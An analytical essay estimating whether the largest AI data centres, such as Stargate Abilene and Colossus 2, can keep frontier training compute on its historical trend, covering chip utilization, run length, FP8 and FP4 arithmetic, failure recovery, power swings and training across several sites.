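Chips spend part of every run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the operations the model needs. Estimates of large runs commonly assume 40 percent, as Pilz and colleagues did. Most of the recent measurements are lower.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20 percent utilization over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent is considered healthy. Software reported utilization for only about a fifth of the work on those clusters, and some of the figures were wrong. For one job, the software overcounted the operations and reported 54 percent, while hardware measurements showed 26 percent.

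xAI's utilization was about 11 percent across some 500,000 GPUs, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called that "appallingly low", but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent. Company-wide figures can include periods of low use between experiments, so they are weak evidence of utilization during a single large run.

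Reflection's figures do describe a single run. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. Utilization was 21 percent when the run was going smoothly and 18 percent on average, because the chips took a while to get back up to speed after each restart. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into work that counted towards the final model, so utilization over the whole period was about 13.9 percent. The formula then gives:

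6,144 × (2.25×10^15) × 0.139 × (1.89×10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.6×10^24 FLOP

The rule for pretraining, six operations per active parameter per token, gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. This is within 10 percent of the first result, but only because the first result allows for lost time. Using the 21 percent that Reflection achieved in steady operation would have made the first result 50 percent higher.

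Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and more experienced companies may do better. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's widely used training software, reports a test in which each of 1,024 H100s achieved 368 trillion operations a second. That is 37 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, though the test used 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips processed tokens about three times as fast, which works out to 44 percent of their 16-bit peak. But this was a speed test rather than a run lasting months, and it forced tokens to spread evenly across the parts of the model, which makes the work easier to divide among chips. Forty percent is therefore possible but optimistic for several hundred thousand chips, especially as an average that includes interruptions.

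Reinforcement learning (RL) probably lowers average utilization further. Beam's main RL run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of pretraining. For each chip updating the model, four or five were generating attempts, and generating text tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If RL takes a similar share of a much larger run, an estimate that assumes pretraining utilization for the whole period will be too high.

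### Why runs seldom last more than a few months

GPT-4's training run reportedly took 90 to 100 days. Since 2020, frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs for notable models of all kinds have become 1.2 times longer each year since 2010.

A company could get more compute from the same chips by training for two years, but it would have no finished model to sell in the meantime, and its hardware and methods would be out of date by the end. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns the second point into a formula. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of L years must start L years before that date, with whatever is available then. If the available resources improve at a continuous rate g, the run achieves an amount proportional to:

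L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the yearly rate of progress, so faster progress means shorter runs. If g counts only better hardware, it is 0.281 a year and the best length is about 3.55 years. If g also counts growth in budgets, it is 1.31 a year and the best length is about nine months.

A later estimate by Epoch AI gives nearly the same answer from different assumptions. It leaves out budgets, because a company can buy and add chips partway through a run, and includes algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given result. If each year hardware gets 1.35 times better per dollar and algorithmic progress is threefold, g is the natural logarithm of 1.35 × 3, or about 1.40. The best length is then 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If algorithmic progress were sixfold, the top of Epoch's range,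 the best length would be 5.7 months.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. It found that past runs were shorter than all of the model's upper limits except the lowest, but that the data don't support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. Nine months is therefore a rough ceiling, and few companies are likely to plan a run that long. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach nine months around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

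### What Abilene could train

For a run that uses all of Stargate Abilene for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, the formula gives:

400,000 × (2.5×10^15) × 0.40 × (8.64×10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5×10^27 FLOP

That is about 170 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the increase comes from having 16 times as many chips, each eight times as fast. The rest comes mainly from assuming 40 percent utilization, whereas GPT-4 probably achieved about 33 percent.

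The result changes a lot with the two less certain numbers:

| Utilization | 60 days (FLOP) | 100 days (FLOP) | 180 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0×10^27 | 1.7×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 |
| 30% | 1.6×10^27 | 2.6×10^27 | 4.7×10^27 |
| 40% | 2.1×10^27 | 3.5×10^27 | 6.2×10^27 |
| 50% | 2.6×10^27 | 4.3×10^27 | 7.8×10^27 |

Even at the 13.9 percent utilization that Reflection averaged, 100 days at Abilene would produce 1.2×10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. A run using the whole site could therefore easily set a record, but getting back to the trend would be much harder.

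Companies may also use far fewer chips than this. Revell (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more on the way (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra*). At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of these GPUs would perform about 9×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

### What the trend requires

The compute needed to match the trend depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate. In each row of the table, the lower figure is based on fourfold growth per year and the higher figure on fivefold growth.

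| Counting from | Starting compute (FLOP) | Required by December 2026 (FLOP) | Required by December 2027 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | 2×10^25 | 8.1×10^27 to 2.1×10^28 | 3.3×10^28 to 1.1×10^29 |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 3.6×10^27 to 8.4×10^27 | 1.4×10^28 to 4.2×10^28 |
| Grok 4's release, July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 3.6×10^27 to 4.9×10^27 | 1.4×10^28 to 2.4×10^28 |

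OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training. Counting from the end of training instead of the release multiplies the requirement by 2.2 to 2.6, which puts even the best case for Abilene in the previous table below the trend for December 2026.

GPT-4's release date is the better starting point for the trend, because the studies that measured it dated models by publication. The new model should then be dated by its release too, since using the date its training ended would overstate the run's compute relative to the trend. If a company finished training in December 2026 and released the model two months later, the run would need 4.6×10^27 to 1.1×10^28 FLOP to match the trend.

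Starting from Grok 4 leaves the lower figures unchanged because that model was on the fourfold growth line. It reduces the upper figures because fivefold growth has less time to compound.

### How the largest sites compare with the trend

At 40 percent utilization, a million H100-equivalents perform about 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The table applies this rate to the largest sites, assuming that one run uses the whole site as soon as the capacity is available. The trend column dates GPT-4 by its release but each new run by the month it ends, so it understates the compute a new run needs to stay on trend.

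| Site and date of capacity | H100-equivalents | Run ends | Compute (FLOP) | Trend (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.11 million | October 2026 | 3.8×10^27 | 2.9×10^27 to 6.4×10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1.02 million | February 2027 | 3.5×10^27 | 4.6×10^27 to 1.1×10^28 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.48 million | March 2027 | 5.0×10^27 | 5.1×10^27 to 1.3×10^28 |
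| Colossus 2, March 2027 (projected) | 2.1 million | June 2027 | 7.2×10^27 | 7.2×10^27 to 1.9×10^28 |
| Cedar Rapids, November 2027 (projected) | 2.3 million | February 2028 | 7.9×10^27 | 1.8×10^28 to 5.5×10^28 |

A full-site training run on a million H100-equivalents would be near the lower edge of the trend's range in late 2026. Colossus 2 had that capacity early enough for such a run to end within the range in October, although SpaceXAI was sharing the site with other companies. Abilene reached a million about four months later, and the compute needed to stay within the range rose by more than half in that time. A 100-day run on all of Abilene can't end before February 2027, when it would be about a quarter below the lower edge.

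Colossus 2 could stay close to the lower edge until mid-2027 if it grows as Epoch AI projects, but the gap is wide by the end of that year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Cedar Rapids. Even that many would produce only 1.2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, less than the 1.4×10^28 needed by December 2027. With the current projection of 2.3 million, a 100-day run would have less than half the compute that the trend requires by the time it ends.

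Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size could move Abilene or Colossus 2 across the lower edge, but not Cedar Rapids.

The sites fall behind because the record for computing capacity at one site grows only about 3.3 times a year. To stay on the trend, the largest run would have to grow another 20 to 50 percent each year from some other source. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that compares training systems instead of sites, estimates a similar rate of 3.55 times a year, based on a rise in peak speed of about 160-fold from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to Abilene in 2026.

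Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Longer runs would have to contribute much more in 2027, because current projections have the largest site growing only about 1.5-fold in the year to November. For the largest run's compute to grow four- to fivefold over that year, changes other than site growth would have to multiply it by 2.7 to 3.3.

Extending a run from 100 to 180 days multiplies its compute by 1.8. Raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent adds a factor of 1.25. Together they multiply compute by 2.25, which isn't enough. A company also can't repeat either improvement for long. The rest would have to come from training across several sites or from using fewer bits per number. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles a Blackwell chip's peak speed, so it could provide the rest if a run got the full speedup.

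## How 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic changes the count

A run that uses 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit can do several times as many operations at the same site in the same 100 days. But shorter numbers are less precise, so each operation may improve the model less. Whether such a run is back on the trend depends partly on whether the operation count is adjusted for this difference.

### What the formats store

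A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest give its digits. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven digit bits. The most common version of FP8 has four exponent bits and three digit bits, and FP4 has two and one. BF16 can represent 128 values from 1 up to but not including 2, FP8 can represent eight, and FP4 only two, 1 and 1.5. FP4 has 15 distinct values in total, and the largest is 6.

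The numbers in a model vary far more than FP4's range allows, so FP4 needs scale factors. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's NVFP4, which divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor that makes its largest number fit the format's maximum of 6. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor is 2. The chip divides a 4.4 in the same block by 2 to get 2.2, rounds that to 2, and later multiplies by 2 to get 4.

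Always rounding to the nearest value can push training in one direction. Nvidia therefore rounds up or down at random for gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2.2.

Chips compute faster with shorter numbers because multiplying them takes smaller circuits, and more of those circuits fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. The gain applies mainly to matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training.

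An FP4 run still does some of its work in higher precision. Nvidia keeps about 15 percent of the network's main layers, mostly the last ones, and parts such as the attention calculations in BF16. It also keeps the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because a single training step changes most of them too little to show up in a 4-bit number.

### Peak speeds by format

The table gives each chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications for the H100, GB200, GB300 and Rubin, halved where Nvidia assumes the chip can skip zeros.

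| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 speed relative to BF16 | FP4 speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | Not supported | 2 | – |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, pointed out the jump in the last row. Going from 16 bits to 8 used to double a chip's speed, but on Rubin it makes the chip 4.4 times as fast. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16, so a company that stays with 16-bit training will gain much less from the new chips.

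This also affects the estimates for sites due in late 2027. A Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents because the measure uses 8-bit speeds, but in BF16 it is only about four times as fast as an H100. If the second phase at Cedar Rapids contains only Rubins, a 100-day BF16 run on the whole site would perform about 4.5×10^27 FLOP. The earlier estimate of 7.9×10^27 was based on the older ratio between 8-bit and BF16 speeds.

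### Evidence that low-precision pretraining works

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of 8-bit pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, a model it trained mostly in FP8. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss. By September 2025, Nvidia was describing FP8 training as "widely adopted".

Most of the evidence for FP4 comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. In its 2025 experiment, Nvidia trained the same 12-billion-parameter model in FP8 and in NVFP4. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares NVFP4 with BF16 on two more models, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model Nvidia has trained in NVFP4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of the method matter.

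| Model | Format | Parameters | Tokens | How much higher the loss was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | FP8 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | Under 0.25% against BF16, in tests on smaller models |
| Nvidia 12B, September 2025 | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% against FP8 for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 test model, December 2025 | NVFP4 | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.6% against BF16 |
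| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | NVFP4 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average, against short BF16 runs |
| Nemotron-H, October 2026 | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% against BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, October 2026 | NVFP4 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% against BF16 |

These gaps in loss have had little effect on benchmark scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after NVFP4 training and 62.62 percent after FP8 training. The NVFP4 version did worse on coding, averaging 56.7 percent against 59.5, though Nvidia suspects that some of this difference was noise.

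The result for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less certain than it looks in the table. Nvidia took the partly trained model at three points, switched it to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured how much the loss improved. Those tokens are less than half a percent of the full run, and each BF16 segment started from parameters that 4-bit training had produced. Nvidia didn't train a second copy in BF16 from the start, and such a model might have done better.

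Some problems with FP4 appear only late in training. Agrusa and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after about 300 billion tokens when every main layer used NVFP4, even with their best method. Keeping the last 15 percent of the network in BF16 prevented this. In their tests, the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A company therefore can't rely on a short test to decide whether FP4 is safe for a long run.

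*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports another side effect. Nvidia trained the model, which has 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. By the end, 7 percent of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero, so the data was no longer changing them, at least at that step. In a smaller comparison, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. Training stayed stable, but it isn't clear whether the effect would do more harm in a longer run.

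Researchers outside Nvidia have found similar gaps in small models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models with up to 7 billion parameters, reports a gap of 0.94 percent with Nvidia's method and 0.59 percent with an improved one.

All these runs used far less compute than the gigawatt sites could supply. By the usual rule for pretraining, Nemotron 3 Ultra used 6.6×10^24 FLOP, about a third of GPT-4's compute. The trend's lower edge for December 2026 is around 550 times larger than Nemotron 3 Ultra's total. FP8 has a longer track record, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the same rule. Leading companies may have trained much larger models in either format without publishing the results.

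#### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in lower precision acts like removing some of the model's parameters. *QuEST* (2025) uses a simple version of this idea:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × eff(P))^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that remain effective at precision P. The researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If 4-bit training had an eff(P) of 0.7, a company could compensate by training a model about 1.4 times as large, which would be worthwhile if 4-bit arithmetic were three times as fast. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggested that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a fixed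 amount of compute, and *QuEST* found the best trade-off at around 4 bits.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) is less encouraging. It found that the formula from Kumar and colleagues fit its low-precision experiments poorly, and that beyond a certain amount of data, adding more makes a low-precision model worse. Larger models, higher precision and smaller blocks all raise that amount. Frontier runs use very large models, which helps, but they also use a great deal of data.

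No settled theory decides between these formulas. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that some treat low precision as shrinking the model and others treat it as adding error, and that both kinds are only fits to experimental data. The formulas are therefore weak evidence about runs hundreds of times larger than those used to fit them.

### Ways of counting the operations

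The simplest convention is to count raw operations, so one multiplication is one FLOP in any format. The pretraining rule also gives this count, because the number of parameters and tokens doesn't depend on the format. But an outsider who starts from the hardware must know or guess the format to choose the right peak speed. Confusing BF16 with FP8 changes the estimate by a factor of 2 on Blackwell and 4.4 on Rubin.

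A second possibility is to convert all operations to BF16-equivalents, the number of operations the same chips could have done in BF16 in the same time. This measures how much hardware a run used, but the conversion depends on the chip. An FP4 operation counts as a quarter of a BF16 operation on a GB200 but only a sixth on a GB300, though it does the same thing for the model on both.

The most informative measure would be the loss-equivalent, the amount of BF16 compute that would have reached the same loss. But finding it takes a set of comparison runs, which nobody will pay for at frontier scale.

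An Nvidia experiment gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute is needed to make up for the higher loss. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 and in MXFP4, an older and less accurate 4-bit format. The loss was about 1.5 percent above the BF16 loss with NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4. Closing a gap of one percentage point therefore took about 36 percent more compute. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.25 percent takes 8 percent more compute, 0.4 percent takes 13 percent more, and 1.5 percent takes about 60 percent more. Frontier models probably need a larger increase, because further reductions in loss take more compute as models improve.

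#### The conventions in datasets and laws

Epoch AI adds up pretraining and post-training operations without weighting them. Its description of the method doesn't mention number formats, but an unweighted sum amounts to counting raw operations.

Legal compute thresholds don't adjust for number format. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting all operations equally, because precision makes only a marginal difference to the capabilities of models trained with the same number of operations. This recommendation is not the Commission's official position. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26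 "integer or floating-point operations", and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same wording.

The experiments support Erben and colleagues on FP8, where the difference in loss is very small. Their argument is weaker for FP4, where a raw count could overstate a run by more than half if the loss gap is as large as in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter experiment.

US export controls on chips account for number format. They multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets the same score in FP8 as in BF16. A training threshold could work the same way, but regulators would need to know which format a company used for each part of a run.

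### The same 100 days at Abilene in each format

Stargate Abilene has about 100,000 GB200s and 300,000 GB300s. In BF16, at 40 percent utilization, they would do about 3.5×10^27 operations in 100 days. FP8 doubles this to 6.9×10^27.

The FP4 figure has to allow for the layers that stay in BF16. If these account for 15 percent of the operations and FP4 is six times as fast, the overall speedup on a GB300 is:

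1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6) ≈ 3.4

On a GB200, where FP4 is four times as fast, the speedup is 2.8. The average across the whole site is about 3.3, which gives 1.1×10^28 operations. Doing everything in FP4 would raise the total to 1.9×10^28, but Agrusa and colleagues' results suggest that such a run could fail.

The table shows how each convention would count these runs. The loss-equivalents use the rough exchange rate from Nvidia's experiment, with a loss gap of 0.25 percent for FP8 and 0.4 to 1.5 percent for FP4.

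| Format | Raw operations | BF16-equivalents | Loss-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.5×10^27 | 3.5×10^27 | 3.5×10^27 |
| FP8 | 6.9×10^27 | 3.5×10^27 | 6.4×10^27 |
| FP4, with 15% in BF16 | 1.1×10^28 | 3.5×10^27 | 7×10^27 to 1.0×10^28 |

A run that started when Abilene reached full size would end in February 2027, when the trend would be at 4.6×10^27 to 1.1×10^28 FLOP. All three runs fall short of that range in BF16-equivalents, but in raw operations the FP8 run is comfortably within it and the FP4 run is at the top. The same chips running for the same 100 days can therefore bring training back to the trend or fall short of it, depending only on how operations are counted.

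Differences in number format also make forecasts hard to compare. Nesov had expected one 2027 training run to use 6×10^27 FLOP in FP8, and now expects about 1.5×10^27 in BF16. On Rubin chips, the two would take about as long, even though the second figure is a quarter of the first.

It isn't obvious which convention gives the fairest comparison with the trend. Most of the large runs behind the recent trend used 16-bit arithmetic, and GPT-4's A100s couldn't do FP8, so counting raw operations gives new runs an advantage. But the trend goes back to 2010, and developers have also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training since then, yet the older figures aren't adjusted for that. Raw operations are the more consistent choice for FP8, since the loss-equivalents are nearly the same. For FP4, it would be better to give the format alongside the total.

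Using fewer bits per number also can't sustain the trend for long. At a growth rate of four to five times a year, doubling a run's operations covers only five to six months of growth, and a company that has moved from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 has few bits left to remove.

The FP8 figure also assumes that utilization stays at 40 percent, but when arithmetic gets faster, chips spend more time waiting for data. In the 8-bit speed test of Nvidia's Megatron software, Blackwell chips reached 44 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is 22 percent of their 8-bit peak. At that rate, 100 days at Abilene would produce 3.8×10^27 operations, which is below the trend even in a raw count. To reach the trend's lower edge in February 2027, an FP8 run on the whole site would have to average about 27 percent of the 8-bit peak.

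By early 2028, even FP8 may not be enough to reach the trend's lower edge, which is 1.8×10^28 operations in February. A 100-day FP8 run on all of Cedar Rapids at 40 percent utilization would perform about 1.6×10^28 raw operations, 3.5 times as many as in BF16 if the second phase uses Rubins.

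## Whether one training run can use a whole site, or several

The earlier estimates for Abilene and Colossus 2 assume that one run can use every chip on the site. But adding chips to a run causes more communication, more failures and larger swings in the site's power draw. These all reduce how much useful training the chips can do, though none sets a fixed maximum on the number of chips.

### How developers divide a run among chips

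In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate gradients from it and update the parameters before the next batch. Large runs usually divide this work in several ways at once.

| Method | What each chip or group handles | What they exchange | What this requires of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the arithmetic in every layer | Partial results, within every layer | The fastest links |
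| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", parts that process only certain tokens | Data for each token, to its experts and back | Fast links between any two chips |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of one set of layers, which the next set needs | Moderate speed, though chips sit idle as each batch starts and ends |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | High capacity, but delays do less harm |

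Tensor and expert parallelism work best within one fast-linked group, such as the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack. The other two can use the slower network between groups. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Meta ran on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. On Meta's network, delays are 7 times longer between racks than within one, and 30 times longer between buildings. Meta therefore ran 12 copies of the model on 8,192 GPUs each, kept every copy inside one building, and sent only gradients between buildings.

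### Batch size

A bigger site mostly allows more copies of the model, and each copy needs its own share of the batch. A larger batch makes the gradients more accurate, so training needs fewer steps. Beyond a critical batch size, though, the extra accuracy hardly reduces the number of steps, so adding more copies saves little time.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that this limit depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted formula, where D is the number of training tokens:

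critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 360 million tokens per batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses a different study and gets 1.1 billion. Both numbers are extrapolations far beyond the experiments behind them. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens.

Suppose a model has 1.5 trillion active parameters, 27 trillion total parameters and 750 trillion training tokens, roughly the proportions Epoch assumes. Training it would take about 6.8×10^27 FLOP, or 100 days on two sites the size of Abilene at 40 percent utilization. Scaling down Epoch's estimate gives a batch of about 670 million tokens, so the run would need 1.1 million steps of 7.8 seconds each. The formula above gives a batch of 225 million tokens and steps of 2.6 seconds. Meta's steps took about 20 seconds.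 Batch size limits a large run mainly because smaller batches mean shorter steps, which leave less time to exchange gradients.

This limit tightens slowly. If a company quadruples its compute and doubles both the model and the data, the critical batch size grows about 1.4 times. For the run to finish in the same 100 days, each step has to be about 30 percent shorter. Batch size therefore shouldn't prevent a run from using a gigawatt site, though the shorter steps make a fast network more important.

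### Chip failures

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 400,000 chips would be interrupted about every eight minutes.

Meta's later figures give two different failure rates. A run with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for that size, describing it in one place as an estimate and in another as production data. For 400,000 chips, the two rates imply a failure every 12 minutes or every 4.5 minutes.

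The usual protection against failures is checkpointing, or saving the state of the run at intervals. After a failure, every chip restarts from the last checkpoint. This works well on tens of thousands of chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs was training productively 97 percent of the time. Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on its 32,000 GPUs.

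Restarts take longer as a run grows. Reconnecting the chips took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the whole restart took up to ten minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

Meta's newer method takes only the affected copy of the model offline. The other copies keep training, and the repaired one fetches their current state before rejoining. Meta calculates that all training then stops for only three minutes after each failure, which raises productive time to 80 percent. The three-minute figure depends on two fixes that Meta hadn't yet retested at full scale. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and was held up for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. With those delays, productive time would be about 72 percent, or 90 percent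 if failures came every 50 minutes.

At the higher failure rate, a full gigawatt site would have a failure every 4.5 minutes, so a three-minute standstill each time would still waste two-thirds of the run.

Google DeepMind's method avoids most of these standstills. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups that train separately and send updates to a central program, which doesn't wait for a group that has failed. In a simulation with 150,000 chips and a failure about every 3.5 minutes, eight groups did useful work 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips.

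The simulated conventional system does much better than Meta's real one because Google assumed the simulated system could reorganize its chips in tens of seconds. How quickly a run recovers therefore matters at least as much as how often it fails. Google used only about a thousand real chips and compared model quality only up to 9 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at the scale of a gigawatt site.

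Another option is to have several groups process the same data, so that the run loses nothing when one fails. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an efficient version of this for up to 600,000 GPUs, but it still needed two to three times as much computation. That would cancel the benefit of using the whole site for one large run.

Some faults corrupt a run's results without stopping it. Meta traced 37 interruptions on its 32,000-GPU run to numerical errors on seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. No restart method helps until engineers find the faulty machine.

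### Power swings

The chips in a run tend to compute at the same time and then wait for data together, so their power use rises and falls together. An H100's power drops by 80 percent almost instantly when it stops computing, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If GPUs use half of Abilene's 824 MW of IT power and their power drops by the same percentage, the site's draw would swing by about 330 MW.

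*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warns of power swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. In a large run the researchers measured, most of the variation occurred 0.2 to 3 times a second. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies in this range, so repeated swings can make them oscillate more and more strongly. In January 2019, a swing of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida set off such oscillations, which stopped only when operators shut the plant down.

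*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the utility Dominion recorded a regular oscillation of about 0.4 swings a second over a year, which it first mistook for a grid fault. A faster oscillation near a group of data centers, at 14.7 swings a second, lasted about two hours. The owner traced it to backup power units, so not every disturbance at a data center comes from training.

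The swings can also damage a site's own equipment. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site developed cracks, according to one unnamed person. Several people also told her that some batteries installed to absorb the swings needed replacing within months or weeks.

Companies have three main remedies:

- **Extra computation.** Software gives the chips unneeded arithmetic while they wait. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes one that reacts in about five milliseconds.
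- **A minimum power level.** GB200 chips can keep drawing power when they have no work. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent.
- **Energy storage.** Batteries or capacitors charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. The design in *EasyRider* spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more.

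Storage wastes the least energy but requires extra hardware. Maintaining a minimum power level wears out the hardware that provides it, so this method has a limited lifetime. Choukse and colleagues expected that lifetime to be reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle puts it at one to two years for some Nvidia racks. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining methods, since the chip settings alone can't satisfy the strictest utilities.

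These remedies make a large run more expensive but don't prevent it. They can also make failures worse. In Meta's test, the power-smoothing system added 45 seconds to the standstill after a failure, which was one of the two problems Meta later set out to fix.

### Training across several sites

A company can also combine sites, so its largest run doesn't have to fit on its largest campus. Google trained the first Gemini model across several data centers, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI describes Gemini 2.5 as having been trained across nearby buildings. In a test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

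Microsoft's network between its Fairwater sites is meant for training a model across several sites. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. He took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. The spending shows that Microsoft is serious about the approach, but not that any particular model was trained this way.

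#### How fast the link has to be

Suppose a company trains the 27-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example on two sites 1,000 km apart. Each site processes half of every batch and sends its gradients to the other. At 16 bits per parameter, that is:

27 trillion × 16 bits = 432 trillion bits per step, or 54 terabytes

If the exchange may add at most 5 percent to a step of 7.8 seconds, it has to finish in 0.39 seconds. The signal takes about 0.005 seconds to travel through the fiber, which leaves 0.385 seconds to send the data:

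432 trillion bits ÷ 0.385 seconds ≈ 1.1 petabits per second in each direction

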